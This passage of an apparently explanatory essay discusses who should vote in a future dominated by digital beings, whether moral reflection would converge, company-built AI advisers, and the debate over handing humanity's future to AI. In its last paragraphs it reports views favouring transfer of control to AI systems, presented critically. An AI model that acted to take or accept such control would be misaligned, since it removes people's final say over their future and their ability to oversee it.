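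It also matters who gets a vote. Forethought expects nearly all future beings to be digital and able to multiply much faster than humans. If they had full political rights, they would soon cast almost every vote. If they had none, most of the beings affected would have no say. Even "one person, one vote" is not neutral here, because applying it requires deciding which beings count as people.

The four conditions make the usefulness reply much stronger. A preserver who faces several holders, a temporary claim, an untouched valley and a vote has much less to fear than one who faces a single council that can bulldoze the valley. But the conditions also conflict, since enforcing a delay takes concentrated power, and keeping holdings dispersed may require permanent guards. Choosing between them requires a view about fairness and freedom, which doesn't follow from the usefulness of resources.

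### Whether reflection would settle anything

If reflection led everyone to the same values, it would matter less who did the reflecting. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful that future agents who care about reflection would move towards values we would endorse, because they would know more and have more time. But they also accept that people's conclusions may depend on their starting points or drift at random. Digital minds might drift especially far, because they would lack the human brain structure that keeps people's values alike.

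The researcher Wei Dai is more doubtful. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so it is hard to arrange a debate in which the better ones win. Wei Dai also thinks that most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may not help enough. People often take up moral positions to gain status, and they can't easily discuss this because admitting it would lower their status. Wei Dai thinks that solving these problems may take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one so convincing that everybody accepts it.

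That standard may be too high. People have changed their minds about slavery and religious persecution without an agreed theory of philosophy. But these changes took centuries and often required struggle, and they don't show that everyone would eventually agree about wilderness or wealth.

Agreement would not be enough either. A commenter on *The option value argument* fears that people might reflect carefully and still endorse harsh punishment of outsiders, or accept a risk of terrible suffering for the sake of a magnificent future. Gathering resources for such people would not be neutral towards their victims.

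Many people would probably reflect with the help of AI advisers. MacAskill would like these advisers to be morally uncertain and to care about finding out what is good. He doubts companies will build them that way, because companies will want models that make predictable moral judgments, keep to the status quo and avoid controversy. If he is right, the views of a few firms could shape everyone's reflection from the start.

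By late 2026, people were openly arguing about whether humans should keep the final choice. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much well-being as possible, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to get it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control of humanity's future to an AI, an idea that most of the public strongly dislikes. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports this, but Williams thinks it is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and other company leaders' statements.

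One writer's estimate is weak evidence about a whole community, and holding an opinion is different from acting on it. But the people closest to the technology may well have different values from the public on whose behalf they would be keeping options open. If reflection doesn't lead the two groups to agree, whoever holds the resources at the end will decide how to use them, and it will matter little to everyone else that those resources could have served their values equally well.
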